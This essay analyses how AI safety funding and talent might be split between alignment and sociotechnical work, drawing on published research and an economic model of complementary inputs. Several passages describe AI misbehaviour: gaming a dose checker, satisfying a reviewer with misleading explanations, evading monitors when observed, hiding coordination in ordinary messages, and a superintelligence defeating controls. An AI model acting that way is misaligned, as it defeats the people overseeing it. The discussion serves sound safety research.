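# How AI safety money and talent should be divided between alignment and sociotechnical work

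## Two kinds of safety work and the question of how to divide resources

AI safety is the field that works to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Much of its early work was on the technical problem of making a capable AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. The field now also employs auditors, security engineers, lawyers and people who study how organisations use software. Funders and researchers disagree about how to divide scarce money and skilled staff among these activities. One camp would put most of the effort into the AI models themselves. The other thinks the models already get too much of it compared with the organisations, rules and working arrangements around them.

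How much money and talent goes to AI safety depends partly on how the term is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) would count any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, whereas many safety researchers reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. They argue that the definition matters in practice because it influences which research gets priority and which experts have a voice in policy discussions. People can disagree about how to divide resources under either definition, but the wider one includes much more research on social harms, so the non-technical share probably looks larger under it even if spending is unchanged.

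### The kinds of work

Most of the vocabulary depends on the difference between a model and a system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes a model as a program that processes inputs and generates outputs, and a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight.

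In a hypothetical case, a hospital deploys an agent that reads patients' notes, drafts medication orders and discharge letters, and books follow-up appointments. A doctor signs the orders. The hospital bought the agent from a software vendor, which built it on a model from a large AI developer.

Alignment work is research that tries to make a model itself pursue intended goals and behave as intended, through training, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) or theory. In the hospital, it aims for a model that reports a missing allergy record instead of guessing, and that does not mark a task as finished merely because its training rewarded finished tasks. It is harder to decide whose intentions count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists several groups whose intentions and values alignment can refer to, including developers,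 users, particular communities and society as a whole. A patient, a doctor and a hospital manager may well want different things from the same agent.

System controls are technical safeguards around a model, such as permissions, monitoring and isolation, that leave the model itself unchanged. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, treats them as a second line of defence that tries to prevent severe harm if the first, training an aligned model, has failed. The paper borrows from computer security the idea of treating the AI system as an untrusted insider. In the hospital, this means that the agent's account can draft orders but not sign them, and can open the records only of patients on its own ward. A separate program checks every dose against safe limits before the order reaches the pharmacy, and a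 nurse can halt the agent mid-task.

Assurance consists of the evaluation, auditing, incident reporting and safety cases that give outsiders grounds to trust a system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Before the hospital's agent reaches a ward, an independent team would test it on the hospital's own record software, and the vendor would write a safety case for that use. After a near miss, staff would file a report that other hospitals could read. The effort varies widely, so a call for "more assurance" has no obvious price. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels for audits of leading AI companies. The lowest is an examination of one system that typically takes a few weeks, and the highest is continuous verification that could detect active deception by the company.

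Governance work is research and practical work on laws, standards, company policies and international agreements about AI. The *Request for Proposals* on this subject from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, invites projects in technical governance, policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis. In the hospital case, governance work would settle who is liable when a doctor signs a wrong order that the agent drafted, whether the hospital must report the error, and what the developer must tell the vendor about the model's known faults.

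Sociotechnical work is the broadest of these terms. It covers work on the people, organisations, rules and deployment settings that determine whether an AI system is safe in use, and it includes both governance and assurance. It also covers everyday practical questions, such as how many drafts a tired doctor can check in an hour before starting to sign them unchecked, or who notices when an agent has been down since midnight. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes the contrast between the two kinds of safety work. Traditional safety engineers work "downstream", for example by assessing a self-driving car together with the road layout and speed limits it will meet. Work on the most advanced AI models is typically "upstream", and looks at features that matter in any application, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

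System controls do not fit neatly on either side of the divide. They are technical, like most alignment work, but they act on the model's setting rather than on the model. Anyone adding up budgets has to decide where to count them, which is one of several difficulties in classifying real organisations.

### What both sides accept

Most participants in the dispute share a two-part premise. The first part is that an aligned model can still cause harm in a badly designed setting. Suppose the hospital's model is honest and does what the doctors want, but the record software has merged the files of two patients with the same name. The model drafts a sensible order from the wrong history, and the doctor, who has forty drafts to get through, signs it. Fixing the record software or reducing the doctor's workload would address this problem more directly than retraining the model.

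*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects similar evidence. One case is a predictive policing study by Ensign and colleagues, in which software sends more police to an area, the police observe more crime there, and their observations feed the next forecast. This loop can escalate even when the observed crime accurately reflects the real rate in the areas police visit. Großmann also cites experiments by Shen and colleagues, who found that groups of AI agents met business goals more effectively than single agents but scored worse on ethical criteria. However, the policing case involves a simple forecasting tool, and Großmann concedes that none of the studies of groups established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. This half of the premise therefore rests more on reasoning and experience with older technology than on any direct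 test. It is still hard to doubt, because people with good intentions already cause accidents in badly run hospitals.

A badly aligned model can also defeat good controls. If the hospital's dose checker rejects large orders, a model that learned in training to get orders through could split a large order into two that are each within the limit. If a second AI system reviews the agent's explanations, the model could learn to write explanations that satisfy the reviewer. Großmann cites Kale and colleagues, who found that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know they are being observed, and Motwani and colleagues, who showed that agents can hide their coordination in ordinary-looking messages. Großmann uses these findings to argue that nobody can guarantee alignment, but they are also a reason to do alignment work, because they suggest that controls around a model will not always hold.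 Shah and colleagues add that it is difficult to supervise a system more capable than its overseer, and that the difficulty grows with the gap.

Großmann, a critic of alignment research, still says it has value and wants it to complement political and institutional measures. Shah and colleagues, who work on alignment, similarly call technical solutions "only half of the picture" and want effective governance beside them. Casper and Mindermann find that no single actor can ensure that AI agents are reliable and secure. A common name for combining these measures is defence-in-depth, which Bengio and colleagues define as several layers of independent safeguards, so that others remain in place when one fails.

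It would be a mistake to read "half of the picture" in Shah and colleagues as half of the budget. Bread needs both flour and yeast, but a common recipe takes about 500 grams of flour to 7 grams of dried yeast. Someone who knew only that both were necessary could not work out that ratio. They also could not decide which to buy next, because that depends on what is already in the cupboard.

No formula specifies how much alignment and sociotechnical work safety requires, and each can sometimes substitute for the other. A hospital whose AI agent runs on a less reliable model, for example, can tighten the agent's permissions. Economists call two inputs complements when more of one raises the value of an extra unit of the other, and their theory shows how much that relation implies about how to divide resources. Without the theory, the shared premise that both kinds of work are needed rules out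 little beyond spending nothing on one of them. Even that limit applies only to total spending worldwide, so a single funder can reasonably spend nothing on one kind if others are paying for it.

### Three questions about allocation

People who argue about allocation are often answering different questions. One is how someone who could direct all the money and staff in AI safety should divide them to reduce harm the most. Claims that the field "overinvests" in alignment, or that governance is "underfunded", are usually answers to this question.

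A funder also has to decide how best to use the next dollar, and the answer can be quite different from the ideal shares. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the best division of $100 million is $60 million for alignment work and $40 million for sociotechnical work, and that other funders have already committed $70 million to the first and $20 million to the second. A foundation with the last $10 million should give all of it to sociotechnical work, even if it believes that alignment deserves the larger share. Giving $6 million of it to alignment, to match the ideal division, would leave the total further from that ideal.

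That calculation assumes that there are enough good projects to fund, which may not be true. EA Funds, a philanthropic grantmaker, is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and opening a Transformative AI Fund that will focus mainly on technical AI safety and AI governance. It expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon and thinks the field has too few organisations. The new fund therefore aims to build "absorptive capacity", the amount of new money a field can spend before the quality of what it buys falls sharply. A funder who thinks sociotechnical work deserves more money may achieve more by helping to start an organisation this year than by giving more grants to the few that exist.

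The remaining question is which career is best for one person. A foundation can divide its budget in any proportion, but most people have one job at a time, and they bring particular skills to it. A health lawyer who retrains in machine learning gives up years of experience that might be rare in AI governance, and a mathematician who moves into policy may give up skills that are rare in alignment research. It also matters who would take the job otherwise. Someone who thinks the world spends too little on governance could still do more good in alignment research if they are better suited to it and few others could fill the post.

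### Who makes the decisions

AI developers are one of the four groups that make most of these choices. They employ their own safety staff and decide what those staff work on. According to AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, companies have invested heavily in red teaming, which means testing a model before its release by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. A company's funding also reflects what it is able to do. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan. These are harms that arise among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. They explain that such risks are much harder for a developer to address and often call for new norms or institutions. That seems a fair division of labour for one firm, but a government can't use it to judge how many resources those risks deserve.

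Governments pay for research and run public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. They can also redirect private money, since a law requiring outside audits obliges companies to buy assurance. Singapore organised the meeting behind Casper and Mindermann's document partly to encourage public and private investment in safety research. The 2026 edition made societal resilience a separate area of research, alongside risk assessment, development and control, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. But it covers technical research and leaves out AI policy research, so its list of priorities is not a guide to splitting money between technical and governance work.

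Philanthropic funders face the choice between the two kinds of safety work most directly, because some pay for both from one budget. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supports technical safety research, governance and policy work, and capacity building, according to Research Connect's grant listing, *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes a smaller funder that concentrates on grants of $5,000 to $200,000 for individuals, independent researchers and new projects.

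Researchers also affect how talent is divided each time they choose a topic or accept a job. A foundation can offer grants for work on hospital procedures, but the grants will produce little if the people who could do the work prefer to study models.

None of the four controls the total, and each has to guess what the others will do. If a foundation pays for interpretability research that a developer would have funded anyway, its grant mostly frees the developer's money for something else.

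## What critics and defenders of alignment research say about budgets

Critics of alignment research rarely name a budget. They usually argue that work on models cannot make AI safe by itself, and then ask for more work on everything around the models. Defenders tend to argue that sociotechnical work is not enough by itself, and then ask for more alignment research. Needing both kinds of work does not determine which should get the next dollar. That requires a further claim about how large some risk is, how soon it will arrive, or what future models will be able to do. Much of the published disagreement is about that claim, which some authors leave unstated.

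### Objections to a technical agenda

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science* in July 2023. They noted that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harms from systems already in use. Britain had just put £100 million into a new taskforce on AI models. Lazar and Nelson objected that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer critical questions, and concluded that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI.

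That conclusion is about what is necessary. *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, on the website of Lazar's research group, makes the claim about amounts explicit, describing Lazar as calling for "more work to be done" on the sociotechnical side. The main support for this step is the staff cuts, which are fairly weak evidence. They show that one kind of work was shrinking, but not that it had been the right size before, or that the savings went to alignment research rather than to new products. The cut teams also dealt with present harms, so a reader who worries mostly about future systems would have to be persuaded that the dangers of those systems also depend largely on institutions and incentives.

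Lazar later gave the two kinds of work more equal weight. In November 2023 he helped organise a meeting that brought AI safety researchers together with researchers on fairness, accountability and transparency, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, reports his view that deep technical work should be combined with an "equally robust understanding" of incentives and power. This would not necessarily require equal funding, since experiments on large models can need a lot of computing power.

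Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) cites the 2023 article's "only a sociotechnical approach" sentence alongside a 2024 British government document that calls for "sociotechnical infrastructure" to understand and govern advanced AI. Critics and governments both use the word "sociotechnical", so it no longer indicates how to divide a budget.

System safety engineers make a related objection, with more detail about how accidents happen. They try to identify and control hazards across a whole system, including its operators and managers. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticizes the first International AI Safety Report for defining a system as only its software, leaving out users, working procedures and training. Anyone who uses that definition will overlook remedies outside the software.

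Dobbe draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson to argue that reliability, meaning how consistently a component does what it should, is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A very accurate facial recognition system can still be unsafe, because it can help a malicious government persecute people. Flying can be safe even though aviation weather models make mistakes, because pilots have live measurements and training in how to respond when the weather changes.

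Spending money on making models more reliable can be worthwhile even if reliability is unnecessary, because it may still be the cheapest way to reduce a hazard. The aviation example also depends on the fact that weather forecasts don't react to the pilot's checks. Dobbe's argument works well for AI systems whose errors resemble bad forecasts, but less well for a model that has learned to get its output past the person checking it. Its implications for budgets therefore depend on how common and how capable models of the second kind will be.

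His remedy is only partly about research. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and thinks that many safety-critical settings should use simpler models, or something other than AI. That could cost a safety funder very little, but hospitals and airlines would lose any benefits of general-purpose systems. He also wants to build up system safety as a discipline, but doesn't say how much that would take or what should be cut to pay for it.

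Dobbe would probably also object to the question of shares. He criticises the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI for putting technical and non-technical measures into separate working groups, when many hazards arise from the interaction between the two. A budget that separates alignment from sociotechnical work has the same fault. A funder who accepted his argument would look for teams that redesign the model's task, the software and the doctor's routine together, and would find their work hard to assign to either category.

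The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, which builds on Dobbe's earlier work, argues that even well-executed tests of models are not enough to prevent harm in use, and that the necessary expertise often lies outside the companies that develop the models. If so, a grant to a hospital's safety team might achieve something that a larger safety team at the developer could not. This is a reason to spread money across more kinds of organisation, but it doesn't show how much each should get.

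### Misuse and what a model can know

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to explaining why extra spending on models would bring low returns. In a March 2024 AI Snake Oil essay, they give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model is not given when it writes the email. A developer could therefore stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails.

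They find the same problem elsewhere. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about biology in general. Someone who wants to discourage vaccination can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later, so even a model that refused every request to write something false would be useful to them. They cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media did 50 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as false information.

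Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must lie primarily outside models. They argue that if a model lacks the information to tell a harmful request from a harmless one, further training can make it refuse more or less often but cannot supply that information. They recommend email scanners and lists of harmful web addresses as defences against phishing.

"AI safety is not a model property" reaches a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. The essay limits its conclusion mainly to misuse and says that it applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the intended task. It also accepts exceptions, such as training models to refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. The essay says that aligning models is not useless. Anyone using it to argue for moving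 money out of alignment research would also have to argue that misuse accounts for most of the risk worth worrying about.

One would also have to assume that models will continue to lack context. That was reasonable for a chatbot that wrote one email and left the rest to a person. But the essay itself mentions a possible system that searches social media profiles, writes the email, takes over the victim's account, steals data and hides the traces. A single agent that did all this would have most of the information that the email-writing model lacked. The argument would still hold if attackers divided the job among several models so that none had the full context, but it probably weakens as people give larger parts of a task to one agent.

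Even where defences belong outside the model, it is unclear whose budget should grow. Companies that run email services already pay for scanners and would not normally count them as AI safety spending. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such defences impose large costs on the rest of society, and think developers should bear some of them. They also favour monitoring users' accounts, because an analyst who can see hundreds of requests has much more information than a model that must judge one. Monitoring is a system control, so this part of their advice does not support spending more on either alignment research or the study of institutions.

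In May 2024, Cullen replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. Cullen agreed with a number of their points but argued that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting. Finding the best place in each case takes skill, and blanket statements that exclude one level do not help. Given the exceptions that Narayanan and Kapoor allow, the two sides are closer than their titles imply.

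Cullen's position is hard to disagree with, but a funder can do little with it until somebody has weighed the individual cases. Measures outside the model could work best for nine out of ten kinds of AI risk, and the tenth could still deserve most of the money if it accounted for most of the expected harm. For many alignment researchers, that tenth risk is an AI system that is more capable than the people in charge of it and does not share their goals.

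### Supervising a model more capable than its supervisors

Geoffrey Irving, who has done safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was until recently chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. He then co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that works on aligning superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. He explained his reasons to the career advice organization 80,000 Hours in an interview that Reed (2026) recorded on 29 June.

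Irving says the leading companies plan to train models to have good character, use models to help supervise the training of other models, and monitor the results closely. He thinks this could work, but he knows of no strong argument that it will keep working once models surpass their human supervisors, because all the evidence so far comes from models that people can still largely check.

Irving gives an example from the board game Go. A program trained only to beat one weak opponent learns tricks that work against that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. Similarly, a model trained to satisfy a supervisor who misses certain errors may learn to make those errors. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which two people debated the answer to a physics problem before a judge who had not seen it. The dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither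 debater could find its flaw, and the honest one could only say that there was probably a mistake somewhere. Irving says nobody has a good solution to this problem, which could affect any method that relies on a model to explain its own work.

These examples explain why some alignment researchers doubt that outside controls will work. A hospital's dose checker, an auditor and a regulator all have to detect a bad result. Reed raised an objection that he attributed to Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, which was that if companies train models on tasks that last a week or a month, the models have no opportunity to learn that taking over the world is rewarded. Irving replied that a plan lasting several years can consist of many tasks that each take less than a week.

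Irving thinks institutions can still be useful against a stronger player, however. As US Senate majority leader, Lyndon Johnson would call a vote when enough of his opponents had left the chamber. Irving thinks a rival with the same skill could have exposed the trick and had the rule changed. AI systems that watch one another might provide a similar check, and people can monitor an AI far more closely than they could a senator. So even on his view, controls fail only if they are badly designed or the systems doing the checking are too weak.

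The case for spending on alignment before the danger is visible depends on the claim that early failures may be impossible to correct. A company that makes a mistake while trying to increase a model's abilities gets a weak model, notices and tries again. If it makes a mistake in aligning a superintelligent model, it may not get another chance. Dobbe's approach relies on learning from repeated experience, as pilots did when they learned to cope with bad forecasts by living through many of them. Anyone who expects early alignment failures to be survivable has much less reason to pay for research in advance.

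Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, although he accepts that it could take ten or more. Resolution's launch post also says the work should start now because superintelligence may come in the next few years and the companies' experimental programmes are unlikely to give much confidence before they train it. An early date makes this research more urgent but also less likely to finish in time. Irving hopes that the field has simply not tried very hard yet and that a few good definitions might bring quick progress, but he says that hope is "not like a lot of probability".

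Resolution's founders compare different kinds of alignment research when they argue about money. They believe that most safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental. They plan a range of projects that combine mathematical theory with experiments, and they expect theory to suit automation because proofs offer a way to check an AI system's work. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* states the aim of putting rigorous alignment research on a more even footing with the leading companies. The founders write that alignment requires progress "on many fronts", but they go on to describe only alignment work in companies, universities and other organisations. They do not argue that the money would do less good in governance.

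Even if true, the premise about capability would not settle that comparison. If no available control can hold a misaligned superintelligence, people could fund better alignment research or delay building the superintelligence. Irving wants both, and said the companies should slow down "now".

### Who will pay for safety and who will use it

Irving thinks the results of alignment research may go unused without government involvement. He suspects that the training methods that work will be slower or more expensive than those that don't, and says a temporary pause might make it feasible to use methods two to ten times slower. A company in a close race may be unable to accept such a delay, but he thinks even a little government pressure could be enough to change that.

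Irving also argues that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave and join governments, because the companies already employ a lot of them and each additional one achieves less. He suspects that researchers stay because each thinks their own project is unique, when the company would probably pick up some of it if they left. He says the result would probably be bad if they all left at once. He made a similar case in *Why I joined AISI* when he joined the British government, calling coordination "important and under-resourced" while insisting that direct technical work remained critical.

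The head of an alignment organisation recommends that alignment researchers go into government. His claim is about the effect of one more person moving, and it rests on his belief that companies have many safety researchers doing experiments, while few people anywhere work on theory and governments struggle to hire senior staff. The argument depends on how many people work in each area, and "many should leave" is hard to act on without those numbers.

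David Krueger, another alignment researcher, argues for sociotechnical work out of the same fear of catastrophe. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a December talk, Krueger (2023) calls safety a common good and says it is expensive, partly because people are slow. A team might need weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do next, whereas an AI system running on its own could act in milliseconds. A company that keeps people involved in its decisions will therefore fall behind one that doesn't.

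Safety is a common good because everyone benefits from it, whoever pays. Krueger imagines a developer who can earn a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about 8 billion people alive, that chance amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. But many people would accept a one-in-a-million risk of their own death for far less than a billion dollars, so a developer who fully understood the danger could still have a selfish reason to go ahead.

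Krueger thinks that progress on alignment could make matters worse for a while. Nobody wants to deploy a system that ignores its instructions, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy. Companies have a strong reason to release it during this interval, which he calls the "ditch of danger". Even if alignment fully succeeded, a superintelligence that obeyed its developer could give one person extreme power, and if everybody had an obedient one, existing laws and norms might be inadequate. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) argues more generally that no field of technical research, including alignment, is certain to help regardless of how people apply it.

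From this Krueger concludes that technical researchers should do much more to support governance, since almost all of what people usually call technical safety work was about alignment. His argument assumes that companies will not bear the cost of safety voluntarily and that governance can make them do so. It does not depend on misuse being the main risk or on future models being weak. The assumption about governance is the more doubtful one. Krueger himself points out that scientists have agreed about climate change for roughly 40 years, with disappointing results. He takes this as a reason to start early on AI, but a sceptic could take it as a sign that money spent on governance achieves little.

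The common-good argument also supports more funding for alignment research than companies would provide, at least where researchers publish their findings for everyone to use. Companies do have a reason to fund some of it. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the British government justified its 2025 programme partly by arguing that solving alignment would remove a major barrier to AI adoption. If that is right, companies should be willing to pay for whatever makes their products reliable enough to sell, which is also the progress that would take them into Krueger's ditch. His reasoning therefore favours outside money for governance and for alignment research that brings no quick commercial return, but it doesn't determine how to divide the money between them.

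### An attempt at common ground

Krueger also co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer et al., 2025) with 13 others. They acknowledge that the various groups disagree about priorities, and look for areas where their aims overlap and projects both camps could support. Most of the discussions behind the paper took place at a workshop in Berkeley in 2023.

Of the agenda's fifteen proposals, seven concern governance, five concern understanding AI systems and three concern AI's effects on society. They include designing liability law, supporting whistleblowers and studying AI accidents in their social context. None of the headings concerns how much money or staff any area should get, and the number of proposals in each area doesn't show how to divide spending, because the proposals would differ greatly in cost.

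The selection method could not have produced such a ratio either. Curtis and colleagues left out ideas that had minimal support among participants or that no available contributor could discuss in depth. These rules are sensible for writing a paper together, but the resulting selection reflects the participants' interests rather than the value of an extra dollar. The paper also excluded proposals that did not involve new research, such as creating public institutions or changing how companies are structured. Someone who accepts Krueger's account of the problem might want to spend most of the additional money on those proposals.

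The fifteen proposals include better interpretability and tests of the reward models that developers use to train AI systems on human feedback. Many funders would count both as alignment work, so a foundation that paid for all fifteen would still spend some of its money on alignment.

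## What the economics of complements implies for shares

People on both sides of the dispute tend to assume that alignment and sociotechnical work make each other more valuable. Economists define this relationship exactly and have a standard method for dividing a budget between two inputs. The method can justify almost any split, because the answer depends on how much each kind of work matters, how much progress on each costs, and how easily one can replace the other.

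### What it means for two inputs to be complements

Let A stand for the amount of alignment work, B for the amount of sociotechnical work and S for the resulting level of safety. The marginal value of alignment work is the extra safety that one more unit of it brings, which in calculus is the derivative ∂S/∂A. The two inputs are complements if this marginal value rises as B rises:

∂²S/∂A∂B > 0

If the sign is negative, they are substitutes. The order of the two derivatives doesn't matter, so the relation runs both ways. If better-run hospitals make alignment research more valuable, then better alignment research makes it more valuable to run hospitals well.

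Suppose S = A × B, where A is alignment work and B is sociotechnical work. With 3 units of alignment work and 2 of sociotechnical work, one more unit of alignment work would add 2 to S, and one more unit of sociotechnical work would add 3. With 2 units of alignment work and 3 of sociotechnical work, the extra unit of alignment work would add more. The inputs are complements in both cases, since the positive cross-derivative means that each input's marginal value grows with the other input. But to decide where to spend one more dollar, a funder needs to know which marginal value is larger.

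The sign of the cross-derivative can also depend on how one measures safety. If S = A × B, then log S = log A + log B, which has a cross-derivative of zero, so on the log scale the inputs no longer count as complements. The best way to divide a budget stays the same, because the division that maximizes S also maximizes log S. For catastrophic risk, the probability of avoiding disaster is probably the most natural scale, but people who say that one kind of work makes the other more valuable rarely specify a scale.

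### Dividing a budget

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, traces it to a 1961 paper on capital and labour by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. With alignment and sociotechnical work in place of capital and labour, it reads:

S = [αA^ρ + (1 − α)B^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ below 1

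The weight α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much alignment work matters. The other parameter, ρ, determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If alignment work becomes 10% more expensive relative to sociotechnical work, a sensible buyer reduces the ratio of A to B by about 5% when σ is 0.5 and by about 20% when σ is 2.

The function has three familiar special cases. As σ approaches zero, S approaches the smaller of A and B, so if alignment is ahead, extra alignment work achieves nothing until sociotechnical work catches up. Economists call this fixed proportions. At σ = 1, the function becomes A^α × B^(1 − α), the Cobb-Douglas function. As σ grows without limit, S approaches a weighted sum of A and B, and the buyer should spend everything on whichever adds more to S per dollar.

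The cross-derivative of the CES function is:

∂²S/∂A∂B = (∂S/∂A × ∂S/∂B) / (σS)

Every term on the right is positive, so A and B are complements whenever σ is positive and finite. Learning that they are complements therefore rules out the weighted sum but does not otherwise narrow the value of σ.

Some economists use "complements" more narrowly. Growiec and Muck, for example, call inputs "gross complements" only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is below 1. Inputs can be complements in the broader sense without meeting this condition. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy that uses labour and AI, with a σ of 2 between them. They are therefore not gross complements, but in the baseline case more AI still raises the value of an extra worker.

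To find the best division, let pA be the cost of a unit of alignment progress and pB the cost of a unit of sociotechnical progress. At the best division, the last dollar must do equal good on both sides, because otherwise moving a dollar across would increase safety. This gives:

(∂S/∂A) / (∂S/∂B) = pA/pB

For the CES function, the left side equals (α/(1 − α)) × (B/A)^(1/σ). Solving for the ratio of quantities gives A/B = [(α/(1 − α)) × (pB/pA)]^σ. Multiplying by pA/pB turns quantities into money:

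spending on A / spending on B = (α/(1 − α))^σ × (pA/pB)^(1 − σ)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the two kinds of work have equal weight, so α is 0.5. A unit of sociotechnical progress costs $1 million, a unit of alignment progress costs $4 million, and the budget is $100 million.

| σ | Alignment's share of the money | Units of alignment progress | Units of sociotechnical progress |
|---|---|---|---|
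| 0.5 | 67% | 17 | 33 |
| 1 | 50% | 12.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 20% | 5 | 80 |

Alignment and sociotechnical work are complements in every row, with the same weights and costs. Only the ease of substitution, σ, differs. When σ is 0.5, sociotechnical work is a poor replacement for alignment, so the buyer still needs a fair amount of alignment despite its high price. When σ is 2, the buyer can get most of the same safety more cheaply from sociotechnical work.

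With equal weights, the costlier input should therefore get the larger share whenever σ is below 1. Whatever the weights, a rise in an input's cost raises its best share if σ is below 1 and lowers it if σ is above 1. Some people see alignment's difficulty as a reason to spend more on it, while others see it as a reason to spend the money elsewhere. Two funders could agree that alignment progress costs four times as much and still reach opposite conclusions, without either making a mistake, if they disagreed about how far other measures could replace it.

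They might disagree because they have different AI systems in mind. A hospital can tighten the permissions of a less reliable model, which suggests that substitution is fairly easy for the systems people use now. If Irving is right that outside checks may fail against a model more capable than its supervisors, substitution would be much harder for such models. The CES function holds σ constant whatever the amount of each input, and it does not include the AI's capability, so a funder might need one value for this year's models and a lower one for their successors.

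The weight α can matter just as much. At σ = 1, the costs drop out of the formula and alignment's share equals α. Alignment therefore gets 90% of the money if α is 0.9 but only 10% if α is 0.1, even though the inputs are complements in both cases. *When causes multiply*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this rule to charitable causes. It recommends that funders divide resources in the ratio of the causes' "output elasticities", the percentage by which the result improves when spending on a cause rises by 1%. If the causes' effects add up instead, the post recommends concentrating on the cause that does the most per dollar.

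Stating α requires choosing a unit of progress, such as a published method, a tested safeguard or a one-percentage-point drop in some risk. Halving the unit halves its cost and changes the corresponding weight, and the two changes cancel out in the formula. A claim that alignment is "more important" or "more expensive" is therefore hard to use by itself, because it may only reflect the choice of unit.

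If "both are necessary" means strictly that there is no safety when either kind of work is missing, the possibilities narrow. The CES function gives that result only when σ is 1 or less, which rules out the bottom row of the table. With equal weights and a fourfold cost, alignment's share would then lie between 50% and 80%. But the weights are unknown too, and an alignment weight of 0.1 with σ = 1 would bring the share back down to 10%. Most people probably mean something less strict. A hospital that spent nothing on training its staff to use AI would be more dangerous, but it would still treat many patients safely.

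### Chains and backups

Much of the discussion of layered safety is about whether protections work, with little about how much research to do. Suppose there are two layers, the model and the arrangements around it, which work with probabilities q1 and q2 respectively. Assume for now that their failures are independent.

In a chain, both layers must work, so the probability of safety is S = q1 × q2. The cross-derivative is 1, which makes the layers complements. For example, a correct hospital order requires both accurate records and a model that draws sensible conclusions from them, so a good model can't make up for software that has merged two patients' files.

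When the layers are backups for each other, harm occurs only if both fail, so its probability is f1 × f2, where f1 = 1 − q1 and f2 = 1 − q2. The probability of safety is one minus that product. Its cross-derivative with respect to q1 and q2 is −1, so the layers are substitutes. For example, a program that blocks unsafe doses matters only when the model has drafted a bad order, so it is needed less often as the model improves.

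Suppose, for illustration, that one layer works with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5. The chain is then safe with probability 0.45, and the backups with probability 0.95. The table shows how much each of these probabilities rises when one layer's probability of working rises by 0.1.

| | Strong layer, from 0.9 to 1.0 | Weak layer, from 0.5 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.05 | 0.09 |
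| Backups | 0.05 | 0.01 |

When two layers form a chain, so that both must work, the weaker one is the better investment. Improving either layer helps only when the other works, and the stronger layer works more often. When the layers back each other up, the stronger one is the better investment, because improving it helps only when the weaker layer fails, which happens half the time.

These figures assume that every improvement of 0.1 is equally easy, which is unlikely. Raising the strong layer from 0.9 to 1.0 means making it perfect, which may cost far more than raising the weak layer from 0.5 to 0.6. For backups, a fairer comparison might be the cost of halving each layer's failure rate. Halving either rate cuts the probability of harm from 0.05 to 0.025, so the funder should halve whichever is cheaper.

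Even then, one layer should not necessarily get all the money just because the layers are substitutes. Suppose every extra $10 million halves the failures of the first layer and every extra $20 million halves those of the second. The first should then get everything. But suppose returns diminish, so that doubling total spending on the first layer halves its failures, while doubling it on the second cuts them by about 30%. The best split is then two-thirds to the first and one-third to the second, although the layers are still substitutes by the definition.

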